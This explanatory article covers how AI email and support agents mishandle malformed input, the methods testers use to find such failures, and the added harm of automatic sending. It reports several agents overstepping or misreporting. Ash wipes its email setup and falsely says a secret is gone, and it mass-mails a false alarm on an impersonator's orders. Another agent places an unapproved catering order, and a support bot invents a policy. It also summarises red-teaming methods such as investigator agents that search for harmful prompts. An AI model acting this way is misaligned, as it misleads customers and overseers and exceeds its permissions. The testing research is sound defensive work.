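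Rewriting a tool's description so that it was false lowered the success rate of one model, Tencent's Hunyuan 3, by about 21 percentage points. In one case, the researchers described a tool for reading text files as able to read only certain file types. Removing a tool or advertising one that didn't exist lowered the success rate by only about five points. This resembles the gap between loud and quiet faults, because a call to a nonexistent tool normally fails with an error, while a false description causes none. Each group had only about 20 cases, and the groups contained different tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

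### Failures without a word of doubt

Xu and colleagues also read the complete records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value, a conclusion or its answer might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the last, it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source again. The agent did not suggest in any of the 30 runs that an instruction, the context or a tool was at fault.

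The agent's first visible error was most often to accept a corrupted value and carry it into later steps and the final answer, which happened in 13 of the 30 runs. In other runs the agent invented an identifier, left out a requirement, wrote faulty code or reached the opposite of the right judgement. A carried-over value can cause further errors in a long conversation, because models may make new errors more often once their context contains old ones.

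The audit is better evidence of what these failures look like than of how often agents overlook bad input. The agent's reasoning contained almost no signs of doubt. But the 27 out of 30 comes only from runs that failed, so it excludes any run in which the agent noticed the problem and dealt with it. The researchers also chose the model that had lost the most on APEX-Agents. Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the alteration, since Kraishan found that two runs of the same task can end differently without any fault.

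One of the researchers' examples shows how an agent can go wrong when a single number is missing. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings, and the buyer is paying only 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million. Once the buyer owns those earnings, investors should value them at the higher multiple. The value added is therefore

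(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million.

The researchers deleted the multiple of 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, as could happen if the notes were carelessly summarized during compaction. The figure still appeared twice in a slide deck available to the agent, and the simulated user would have supplied it on request. The user's message also mentioned the buyer's multiples, but the agent dismissed that instruction as irrelevant. It searched the deck only for the earnings and multiplied them by the one multiple it had. It reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the price of the company, not the value added by buying it.

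## How testers find these failures before users do

Xu and colleagues could trace that wrong answer to a missing number because they had deleted the number themselves. A tester who breaks an input on purpose knows what is wrong with it and can describe a good reply in advance. With real mail, nobody at the furniture company knows that "order.csv" is empty until somebody opens it.

### A fixed suite of broken messages

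In the easiest test, developers send the agent a list of bad messages after every change. *Malformed Inputs*, an evaluation from LatticeFlow, which sells AI testing software, covers six kinds of bad message. The table gives an example of each for the furniture company.

| Kind of message | Example | A reply that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, blank or one character | An email that contains only a full stop | Asks what the customer needs |
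| Oversized or cut off | "Please change my delivery to" | Asks for the rest |
| Non-text noise | A question about desks, broken up by emoji and invisible characters | Deals with the question |
| Unexpected or mixed language | A request that switches from English to Polish mid-sentence | Deals with the request |
| Structured noise | A page of web code with a request for an invoice in the middle | Deals with the invoice |
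| Gibberish | "asdf lkjh qwer" | Asks the customer to rephrase |

The software sends each message with no earlier conversation. If the service returns an error instead of a reply, that counts as a request failure. Otherwise a judge model classifies the reply as graceful, off target or broken. In LatticeFlow's example of an off-target reply, an assistant receives random letters, offers to help with "that cancellation" and asks for a booking reference.

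The noise and gibberish messages are byte-for-byte identical in every run, so a developer can use them to compare two versions of an agent. The software writes the other messages for each company, based on a description of what the company's assistant is for.

LatticeFlow reports the share of graceful replies separately from the share of requests that failed. This separation is useful because missing replies, like those in Instinct's outage, are easier to correct than wrong ones. An agent that returns an error on 5% of malformed messages may therefore be safer than one that answers them all.

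The suite would probably have missed the failure in Dana Reyes's case, because none of the six kinds involves an attachment or a tool result. The judge also checks only whether the assistant engaged with the right request, and LatticeFlow says the evaluation does not "penalize made-up details". Reyes asked for confirmation of her order, so a reply confirming 24 invented chairs could pass as graceful.

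The furniture company could add its own cases, such as an empty file, a table with headings but no rows, or an email that mentions an attachment but has none. It could also adopt a stricter rule and fail any reply that states a quantity, price or date the agent had no source for. The tests would still cover only the cases somebody had thought of, and few people would think of a letter from a dead customer's executor.

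### Changing one thing in a task the agent can do

An agent may score low on such a suite because of the broken input or because it is bad at the task anyway. A perturbation test distinguishes these causes by starting with a task the agent can already do and changing one part of it.

Suppose a tester at the furniture company picks an old email in which a school asks the company to confirm the order in "order.csv" and give a delivery date. The file lists 30 desks and 32 chairs, and a test copy of the delivery system returns 14 May. Before running the test, the tester writes down that the agent passes only if its last email gives those quantities and that date, and none of its emails contains a quantity or date from anywhere else. The agent's email tool saves emails to a folder, so none reach the school.

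The tester runs the task 50 times, and the agent succeeds in 48 runs. She then replaces the file with an empty one of the same name and changes nothing else.

Next she has to check that the altered task can still be solved. A colleague tries it using only the information and tools that the agent has. He opens the file, finds it empty and asks the school to send it again. Another model plays the school and, as instructed, sends the full file when asked, so he can confirm the order.

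Without this step, the tester might blame the agent for a fault in the test. If the simulated school had sent a second empty file, no agent could have succeeded. Such faults are common. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 872 conversations from an existing test with simulated users. In 244 of them (28%), the simulated user had made an error that mattered to the task.

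The tester runs the altered task 50 times. To test a possible remedy, she then adds a line of ordinary code that writes "order.csv is empty (0 bytes)" into the context and runs the task another 50 times. The results below are invented.

| Version | Correct | Invented quantities | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty file | 31 | 17 | 2 |
| Empty file, with a note of its size | 50 | 0 | 0 |

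The success rate fell from 96% to 62%, or by 34 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this, she calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.96 × 0.04/50 + 0.62 × 0.38/50) ≈ 0.074.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly 19 to 49 points, about two standard errors either way, so the drop is real. The tester concludes that the agent fails the test, because it invented an order in about a third of the runs with an empty file. She also knows that the empty file caused the drop, because nothing else changed.

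Kraishan found that agents vary from one run to the next even without a fault, so the repeated runs were necessary. If she had run each version only once, she would have had about a 60% chance (0.96 × 0.62) of seeing both succeed and missing the problem.

The same procedure works on tool results, where it is a form of fault injection. The tester makes the delivery system return last week's date, checks that the agent could find the right one another way, and compares the runs. But the procedure only tests causes the tester already suspects. Each cause also needs its own set of runs, and two changes that are harmless separately may cause a failure together.

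### Training a model to find the prompts

Automated search reduces the dependence on the tester's imagination. The tester describes a bad reply, and software looks for inputs that produce it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to do this, which they call investigators. The training has three stages:

1. The researchers send ordinary prompts to the target model and record its responses. They then train the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the response.
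2. The investigator writes several prompts for a response that the researchers want to see. Software calculates how probable the target model makes that response after each prompt, and further training favours the prompts that did better.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage with a penalty on prompts like those already found. Without the penalty, the investigator tended to settle on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the desired text.

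The overall aim is to maximise

average log-probability of the response + β₁ × variety − β₂ × unnaturalness,

where β₁ and β₂ set how much the last two terms count. Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, a measure of how widely they differ. Unnaturalness is high if the target model itself finds the prompts improbable as text. This last term matters for a company worried about accidents, because an earlier search method often found strings of gibberish that no customer would type.

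When a tester can describe a bad reply but not give its exact words, Li and colleagues train one model to write replies that fit the description, as judged by another model. The investigator then looks for prompts that elicit those replies.

The test covered 3,600 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls, and targeted Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. For 85.2% of the misconceptions, the best of 25 prompts got the target to support the false claim. With 75 prompts from three rounds, the figure rose to 93%. An investigator with only the first stage of training reached 81.7%, so the later stages added little in this case.

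The investigator was trying to cause errors and had 25 attempts at each, so the 85.2% doesn't measure how often the model hallucinates in ordinary conversations. The same small model also served as the judge. One successful prompt was a first-person story by someone turning into a vampire. The target continued it with a passage about an enzyme in vampire saliva, which most readers would call fiction.

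Prompts found on one model may not work on another. In a separate experiment with harmful requests, the prompts that Li and colleagues found for the small Llama model succeeded on 98% of requests to a larger Llama, but only 26% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The furniture company would therefore have to run the search on its own agent, and could describe the bad reply as one that states a quantity found in neither the email nor its attachments. But this investigator writes a single text prompt, so the company would have to extend it to produce broken files before it could find a case like Reyes's.

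In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six newer open-weight models and collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. Some were dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, and others were relatively harmless, such as making up the user's name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Testers who tried only malformed messages would have missed this failure, because the question was well formed.

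After finding such a prompt, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled it many more times to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. Testers need this step because a failure found once could be a fluke or could affect every customer who writes something similar.

### Replies too rare to find by sampling

An investigator learns from prompts that work at least occasionally. If the target model gives the bad reply once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of a few dozen will almost certainly contain none, and the investigator can't tell which prompts came closer. Transluce, the non-profit research lab behind *WeirdChat*, addressed this in June 2025 with the "propensity bound". According to *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the bound is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses fit a description.

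A tester can put a lower bound on how often a model does something without seeing the behaviour in a normal sample. Suppose a helper model writes three different emails that each confirm an invented order. For each email, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the target model assigns to its tokens, which gives the chance that the target would write exactly that email. If the three chances are 0.00004, 0.00003 and 0.00002, they add up to 0.00009, so the target must invent an order in at least 0.009% of replies, or about once in 11,000. The true rate could be far higher, because an invented order can be worded in many other ways.

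Transluce searched open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, by guiding investigators towards prompts that raised its lower bound. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. A low bound would not have shown that the models were safe, because the actual rate could still be high.

A developer who has two versions of a model can also make a rare behaviour more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to exaggerate whatever changed between them. At each step, both versions score every possible next token. The software then chooses the token from new scores:

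amplified score = score after training + α × (score after training − score before training).

The number α sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose that, after reading an empty file, a model can begin its reply with a token that leads to a request for the file or one that leads to an invented order. Extra training on cheerful order confirmations has raised the invented order's score from 1 to 3 and left the request's score at 8. With α = 1, the invented order's amplified score is 3 + (3 − 1), or 5. These scores give a 0.09% chance of starting an invented order before the training, 0.67% after it and 4.7% with amplification.

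Goodfire, an AI research company, trained a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5% was bad. The model then gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 attempts, or once in 30 with α = 0.3. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts in the first case and 89 in the second.

The right α depends on how much the two versions differ, and Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20. If α is too high, the text stops making sense. Amplification is designed to exaggerate how often a behaviour occurs, so Goodfire recommends it for detecting behaviours, not for measuring how common they are.

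Because the method amplifies differences between the two versions' scores, it can't reveal a failure that both are equally likely to make, such as inventing an order. It could expose a habit that a company's own extra training had introduced, but not one already in the model the company started from. The tester also needs both versions' scores for every token, so the method is mainly for people who train models or use open ones.

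### Evolving a difficult customer

Much unusual input comes from the way customers write. Developers often test agents on conversations with a simulated customer, but Xie and colleagues argue that these simulated customers are too cooperative. Their method, TIPER, searches for a persona (a written description of how the simulated customer behaves) that makes a particular agent fail.

TIPER starts with the persona of the test's ordinary simulated customer. A model reads that customer's conversations with the agent, identifies a customer behaviour that may have exposed a weakness, and rewrites the persona to emphasise that behaviour. Software rejects the new persona if it is unclear, tied to one task or nearly the same as an earlier one. If the persona passes and lowers the agent's score, a judge examines the failed conversations. TIPER discards the persona if too many of them failed because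 the simulated customer broke the task, for instance by changing its goal. The remaining personas are the starting points for further rounds. At the end, the researchers choose the persona that lowered the agent's score the most and test it on tasks that were not used in the search.

GPT-5.4 scored lower with the chosen persona in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. Its average score fell from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecoms support, and from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail, the setting most like the furniture company's. Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six other agents in four kinds of task. The score fell in all 28 combinations of agent and task, by a median of 22.9 points.

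Ordinary customer behaviour caused these drops. The simulated customers gave little information, added requests one at a time or left the agent's wrong assumptions uncorrected. The agents tended to lose track of what the customer wanted or to trust a customer's claim without checking it. These results agree with Laban and Hayashi's finding that models do worse when instructions arrive in pieces, and extend it to newer models.

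The search chose these personas because they caused failures, so the drops don't show how an agent does with average customers. The drops also depend on which model plays the customer. With the same telecoms persona, the drop was 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 played the customer, as it did during the search, but 4.9 points when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Some of the drop may therefore come from the way GPT-5.4 acts out the persona, and real customers may behave differently from both models.

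Removing the checks made the search less effective. The drop in telecoms was only 10.5 points without the judge's check for broken tasks, and only 4.3 without the screening of new personas. Xie and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted search wastes effort on tricks that spoil one task and don't work on others. If so, checking that a task is still solvable makes the search more effective as well as fairer to the agent.

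Anthropic's testing tool Petri has a similar structure. One model, the auditor, simulates a scenario for the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used it to check every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage, rather than for mistakes about empty files, but a tester could write a scenario with an empty file. The model under test might notice that the scenario is artificial, a problem that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to reduce, and read "order.csv" more carefully than it would in a real inbox.

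### Reading real mail

Real mail contains inputs that no tester or search has come up with, and the company already has a lot of it. A reviewer can read old conversations along with the attachments and tool results the agent received.

Reading complete records can reveal causes of failure that no test was designed to find. According to 3Blue1Brown's profile, Transluce used its analysis tool Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a programming test. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, though the test's instructions never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concluded that the timeouts explained the lower score. These records came from test runs, but a support agent's records could also reveal unexpected causes of failure.

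A random sample of mail often misses rare inputs. If one email in 500 has an empty attachment, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. The company can use ordinary code to pick out every email with an empty file, unusually long text or a tool error, and have someone read those. It still needs a random sample of the rest, because code can only pick out problems that somebody has described.

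Before the agent goes live, the company can also run a draft-only trial. The agent drafts a reply to every incoming email, but employees answer the customers themselves, ideally before they see the draft. A reviewer then compares the two replies. If the employee asked Reyes to send her file again and the agent thanked her for 24 chairs, the reviewer can easily spot the agent's mistake, and Reyes never receives the faulty reply.

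Such a trial can show how often the agent makes a first error, but not how errors accumulate once the agent writes the replies itself. The company never sends the agent's drafts, so each conversation continues from the employee's correct reply. The context therefore never contains the agent's own earlier mistakes, which made further mistakes more likely in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The tester could check for this effect with simulated conversations that continue from the agent's drafts.

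### What 300 clean tests show

In the hypothetical perturbation test, the agent got all 50 replies right once the context included the file's size. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a 5% failure rate, because an agent that still invented an order 5% of the time would have an 8% chance (0.95^50) of getting all 50 right.

If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the tester can't rule out at 95% confidence:

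p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Wrong replies per 10,000 such emails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even if all 300 tests pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one of the 300 fails, that limit rises to about 1.6%.

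The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. Testing 300 emails with empty attachments doesn't show how the agent handles garbled scans. The tests must also be independent, and running each of six broken files 50 times does not count as 300 independent tests. If one broken file in ten is of a kind the agent mishandles, there is a 53% chance (0.9^6) that none of the six is of that kind, and repeating the runs does not change that chance.

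A tester can learn more from each email by running the agent on it many times and estimating the chance of a bad reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such estimates to predict failures across far more queries than they test.

These chances differ greatly between queries, and a few queries account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest chance, p, rises with the number of queries, and that −ln(p) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time that number increases tenfold.

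Suppose the furniture company estimates these chances for 1,000 test emails. The riskiest 1% have at least a 0.01% chance of a bad reply, so −ln(p) is 9.2 at that cut-off. The riskiest 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance, which gives 6.9, a quarter less. If the pattern continues, the values for the riskiest email in 10,000 and in 100,000 are 5.2 and 3.9. These correspond to chances of about 0.6% and 2%. The company would thus expect an email with a 2% chance of a bad reply among its next 100,000, although the worst in its test had a chance of around 0.1%. (Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values, which is more reliable than using two.)

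They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast of 1% could therefore mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but knowing only that all 900 queries had passed would have given no forecast.

Estimating very small chances by repeated sampling takes a great many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from token probabilities. This works best when the tester knows the exact words of the bad reply, which isn't possible for an invented order that could contain any numbers. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. Jones and colleagues note that trial data can help with this but can't account for changes over time. If a spreadsheet update began producing empty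 exports next spring, for example, the company's forecast would be useless.

### When the grader accepts a wrong reply

All these numbers depend on recognising bad replies. When there are thousands to grade, testers usually have another model do it, and that model may accept a made-up answer because it is fluent, just as a customer would.

Automated search makes a weak grader more of a problem because it finds the cases the grader gets wrong. When Chowdhury and colleagues searched for responses that encouraged self-harm, an early version of their judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement. They had people label the conversations the search found, revised the judge's instructions where its verdicts differed from the labels, and repeated this until the verdicts and labels consistently matched.

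Xie and colleagues had people review 150 failed conversations that their automatic checks had accepted as valid. The task was still valid in 148 of them, and the reviewers could identify an error by the agent in 143 of those. So nearly all the failures this system reported were real. But the audit didn't examine conversations that the system had scored as successes, and for a company that sends replies automatically, scoring a wrong reply as a success is worse than a false alarm.

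The rule of three can take this into account. If the grader catches a share s of wrong replies, the tester sees failures at a rate of only p × s, so the limit after n clean tests becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × s).

If 300 tests produce no flagged failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% with a grader that catches every wrong reply, 1.25% with one that catches 80%, and 2% with one that catches half. A grader that is given only the reply and not the empty file may catch almost no invented orders, in which case even 30,000 tests with no flagged failures would be little evidence that invented orders are rare.

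The furniture company can measure s by planting errors. A tester takes 100 correct replies, changes a quantity or a date in each, and counts how many the grader rejects. The result holds for errors like the planted ones, so she should include whole invented orders as well as single wrong digits. She can also rely less on the grader by using ordinary code to check replies for known values. In the test with the school's order, the code would look for 30 desks, 32 chairs and 14 May. It needs to accept "thirty" as well as "30", or it will reject correct replies for their format, as Sánchez's grader did.

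## What automatic sending adds to the harm

A grader that misses an invented order matters less if the agent only writes drafts. Suppose the confirmation to Dana Reyes, which lists 24 chairs, 6 desks and delivery next Thursday, is still in the furniture company's drafts folder. An employee can delete it before anyone outside the company sees it. If the software sends it automatically, Reyes may give away her old desks on Wednesday because she expects the new ones the next day.

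### The same email, drafted or sent

An employee who reads the draft without opening the attachment may still know that no lorry goes out on Thursdays. With automatic sending, Reyes is the first person to read the email and has no way of knowing that.

The company also can't reliably take a sent email back. Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it, but after delivery the recipient's mail provider has its own copy.

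Even the copies in an agent's own account can be hard to remove. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents were built on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts. One researcher pressed an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up, with the researcher's approval, and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

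A company can send a correction, which works if it arrives before the recipient acts on the mistake. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Syracuse University article on the law of AI customer service, describes a support bot that gave a customer an 80% discount code it had no authority to offer. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner noticed, cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained the mistake. A correction on Thursday afternoon would help Reyes less, because Reyes's desks would already be gone.

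### A policy that did not exist

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, began logging some users out when they switched between computers. When one of them asked customer support about it, an AI support bot called "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*), although Cursor had no such policy.

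The user complained on Reddit and said they were leaving. Others said they were cancelling too, including one who ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the news spread quickly among developers, some of whom also objected that the company had not told them Sam was a bot.

According to Fisher, the company answered on Reddit about three hours after the complaint. Michael Truell, one of its founders, wrote that "we have no such policy" and that the email was an incorrect response from a "front-line AI support bot". He added that the company had recently changed how it secured logins and was investigating whether the change had caused the problem.

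Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report by The Register, reports that the logouts probably came from a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which processes finish. The bug created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Cursor fixed it, refunded the developer who had raised the issue, and began labelling the AI answers in its support email. It kept using AI as the first filter for that email.

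The customer's question was well formed, so a check for malformed input would have let it through. The situation was unusual because the logouts came from a new bug that the company had not yet diagnosed. The bot's sources almost certainly didn't contain the right explanation, and the best available answer was that the company didn't know and would look into it. The invented policy was plausible because many software subscriptions limit the number of devices.

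An employee reading a draft of Sam's email would have had a good chance of catching the error, since it concerned the company's own rules. Customers lacked that inside knowledge, and eWeek reports that they took the policy at face value. It also seemed to match their experience, because Cursor was logging them out when they changed machines.

Sam also gave the false answer about the policy to "several customers", according to a New York Times excerpt reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. A new bug is likely to cause this, because it affects many users at about the same time and leads them to ask the same question.

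Nobody outside the company knows how many users cancelled because of the mistake. The evidence is mostly users' public announcements that they were cancelling, and some of them may have stayed. Others may have left because of the logouts, which were real, rather than because of the mistake.

### Who answers for a false reply

Cursor withdrew the false policy, but a company may also have to pay for what its software tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said.

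When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduced fare. But according to a page on Air Canada's website that the chatbot had linked to in its answer, the policy did not cover applications made after travel.

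The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- This reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The link did not excuse the airline, because Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

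On this reasoning, Cursor's new labels would not be a complete defence. Both sides in the case accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, but Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on the answer. A label may make customers more careful, but the reply is still the company's statement.

The reach of the decision is less clear. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but also treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the software may not have been a language model. The airline also relied on contract terms without supplying a copy, and a better-prepared company might do better.

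If the same reasoning applied to email, Reyes would have to show a loss, such as the fee for movers who came on a day when no furniture was delivered. The draft could not have cost her anything, because she would never have read it.

When an agent writes from a person's own account, its messages go out under that person's name. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Screenshots from a Reddit discussion reached millions of people that September. But IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that the email was sent.

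The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT's description of what it had done, which is weak evidence. Ash, for example, described deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. The email itself, with the headers that record its delivery, would be much better evidence. Until such evidence appears, the story rests on one user's account and can't establish what ChatGPT did.

### Eight wrong replies a day, then 360 in three hours

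Suppose the furniture company's agent answers 2,000 messages a day. If 1% of them (20) are unusual and the agent gets 40% of those wrong, it sends 8 wrong replies a day, which are easy to overlook among 2,000. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the agent answers ordinary messages correctly.

Then a faulty update breaks the contact form on the company's website. The form starts resubmitting old enquiries, 300 an hour, with each customer's name and email address but no message. If the agent gets 40% of these wrong too, it sends 120 wrong replies an hour. When somebody notices three hours later, it has sent 360, as many as in 45 ordinary days.

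During such a burst,

wrong replies = messages per hour × share answered wrongly × hours until someone notices.

The last term depends partly on how closely the company watches the agent, though the company can't choose when a form breaks. The table keeps the other two terms fixed.

| When someone notices | Malformed messages | Wrong replies | Equivalent in ordinary days |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 15 minutes | 75 | 30 | About 4 |
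| After 3 hours | 900 | 360 | 45 |
| The next morning (14 hours) | 4,200 | 1,680 | 210 |
| On Monday, after a Friday evening failure (62 hours) | 18,600 | 7,440 | 930 |

Using 40% for the burst is a simplification. The 20 unusual messages on a normal day differ from one another, so the agent will handle some well and others badly, but the 900 messages from the broken form are almost identical. An agent that recognises a blank enquiry might get nearly all of them right, and one that doesn't might send close to 900 invented answers. The company's past error rate is little help in predicting which will happen.

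If the agent only wrote drafts, the broken form would produce a long queue of them. An employee who opened the first few would see that the enquiries were blank, and the company could delete the drafts before any customer received one. An automatic hourly limit on sent emails would also shorten the burst.

An agent can send a false message to many people even when nothing is wrong with its input. In March 2026, an agent called Gaskell emailed a Semafor reporter to offer an "exclusive" on a technology networking event it was promoting. Seven agents were organising the event, overseen by three people. When the reporter asked, they learned that Gaskell had offered the same exclusive to others. Each email could look fine to someone who read it alone, because the offer was false only because Gaskell had made it several times.

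In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, described an invented emergency and told the agent to warn everyone. Ash emailed its full mailing list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. The deception was deliberate, so the case doesn't show that agents raise false alarms by accident, but an accidental one could go out just as fast.

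### When people answer

Customers often answer a sent message, and the software adds their answer to the agent's context. If Reyes writes back "Thursday is perfect, thank you", an employee or another model that checks the conversation later will find both sides agreeing on the invented date. If the reply is only a draft and an employee deletes it, the software can leave it out of the context, and then the mistake can't lead to further errors of the kind that Sinha and colleagues measured.

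A customer who gets a strange email from the furniture company will probably complain by replying to it, and the agent answers mail sent to that address. Unless the software passes complaints to a person, the agent may defend its first answer, and the employees who could repair the form won't hear about the problem. The Cursor customer complained on Reddit, and the company posted its correction there too.

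When nobody reviews replies before they are sent, the agent has to get every later reply right as well. Semafor's reporter kept writing to Gaskell and asked which other reporters it had contacted. Gaskell declined because the list was confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell supplied the names along with some of the emails. The reporter also learned from the logs that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

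The request for logs was unusual input for a publicity agent, though the reporter was testing the agent on purpose and the information it gave away was apparently true. Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, told Semafor that the agents don't distinguish between public and private conversation. Someone reading a draft of the email might well have recognized the difference, but the company can't take back a list of names once a reporter has read it.

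An agent can keep replying when nobody has written back. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly answered emails it had already answered, because the instruction didn't specify when to stop. Over several days, they first asked the agent to devise its own way of keeping track, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Because the agent sent its replies automatically, the duplicates went to people instead of collecting in a drafts folder.

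Agents can also misread their own messages. In the same study, an agent called Flux saw its own posts in a chat channel, took them for posts by a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. It recognized the mistake after about six minutes. An email agent could make a similar mistake if a mailing list sent the agent's messages back to it, though the study did not test this.

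Two agents might answer each other indefinitely, for example if the furniture company and one of its suppliers both automated their email. When the researchers instructed Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents stopped it. Because the agents had been told to reply, this is poor evidence that such loops start by themselves. An earlier exchange looked like an accidental loop, and the owner panicked and shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

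*Agents of Chaos* describes individual cases and does not estimate how often agents fail. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, gave the agents unusually broad permissions, and did not follow OpenClaw's own security recommendations. The repeated replies are the most relevant case for an ordinary company because they followed from a simple instruction that nobody intended as an attack.

### The case for sending automatically

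Automatic sending helps most when the agent handles a bad input correctly. Ash did so at least once, when a researcher's email arrived with nothing in the body and Ash replied that the message was empty and invited the sender to try again. That reply was right, although the researcher later used the missing email as a pretext for extracting other people's messages. If the furniture company's agent sent Reyes a reply like that within a minute, she could export her file again while she still had the spreadsheet open, whereas she would lose two days if the reply waited as a draft over the weekend.

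Companies also send replies automatically because they receive so much email. At four minutes per email, answering 2,000 emails a day takes about 133 hours, or 17 people working eight-hour days. Many companies with that much mail will not hire 17 people to answer it, so their customers may get either an automatic reply or a very late one.

Employees also make mistakes. If the furniture company's staff got 1% of 2,000 daily replies wrong, they would send 20 wrong replies a day, compared with the agent's 8. Even careful written work contains errors, as the decision on Moffatt's claim shows. It lists two fares that add up to $1,640.36 but gives the total as $1,630.36, so the damages appear to be $10 too low. Moffatt had used the correct total, and the tribunal member mistakenly changed it.

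Companies have drawn different conclusions from their experience. Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025) reports that, eight months after the invented policy, Truell said AI had automated roughly 80% of the support tickets from Cursor's own employees. An employee who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague, so a mistake there probably does less damage than one sent to a customer. In February 2025, the payment company Klarna reversed its plan to replace all its human customer service agents after complaints about its chatbot's errors, according to a security executive quoted by Goldman. Neither example includes the error rates of people and software on the same mail, which a fair comparison would need.

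In the invented example, the agent makes 12 fewer mistakes a day than the staff would. One burst of 360 wrong replies cancels 30 days of that advantage, and a burst that lasts all weekend cancels 620 days. Whether automatic sending leads to fewer wrong replies overall therefore depends heavily on how often bursts happen and how soon somebody stops them. An average error rate measured on ordinary days would not include the bursts.

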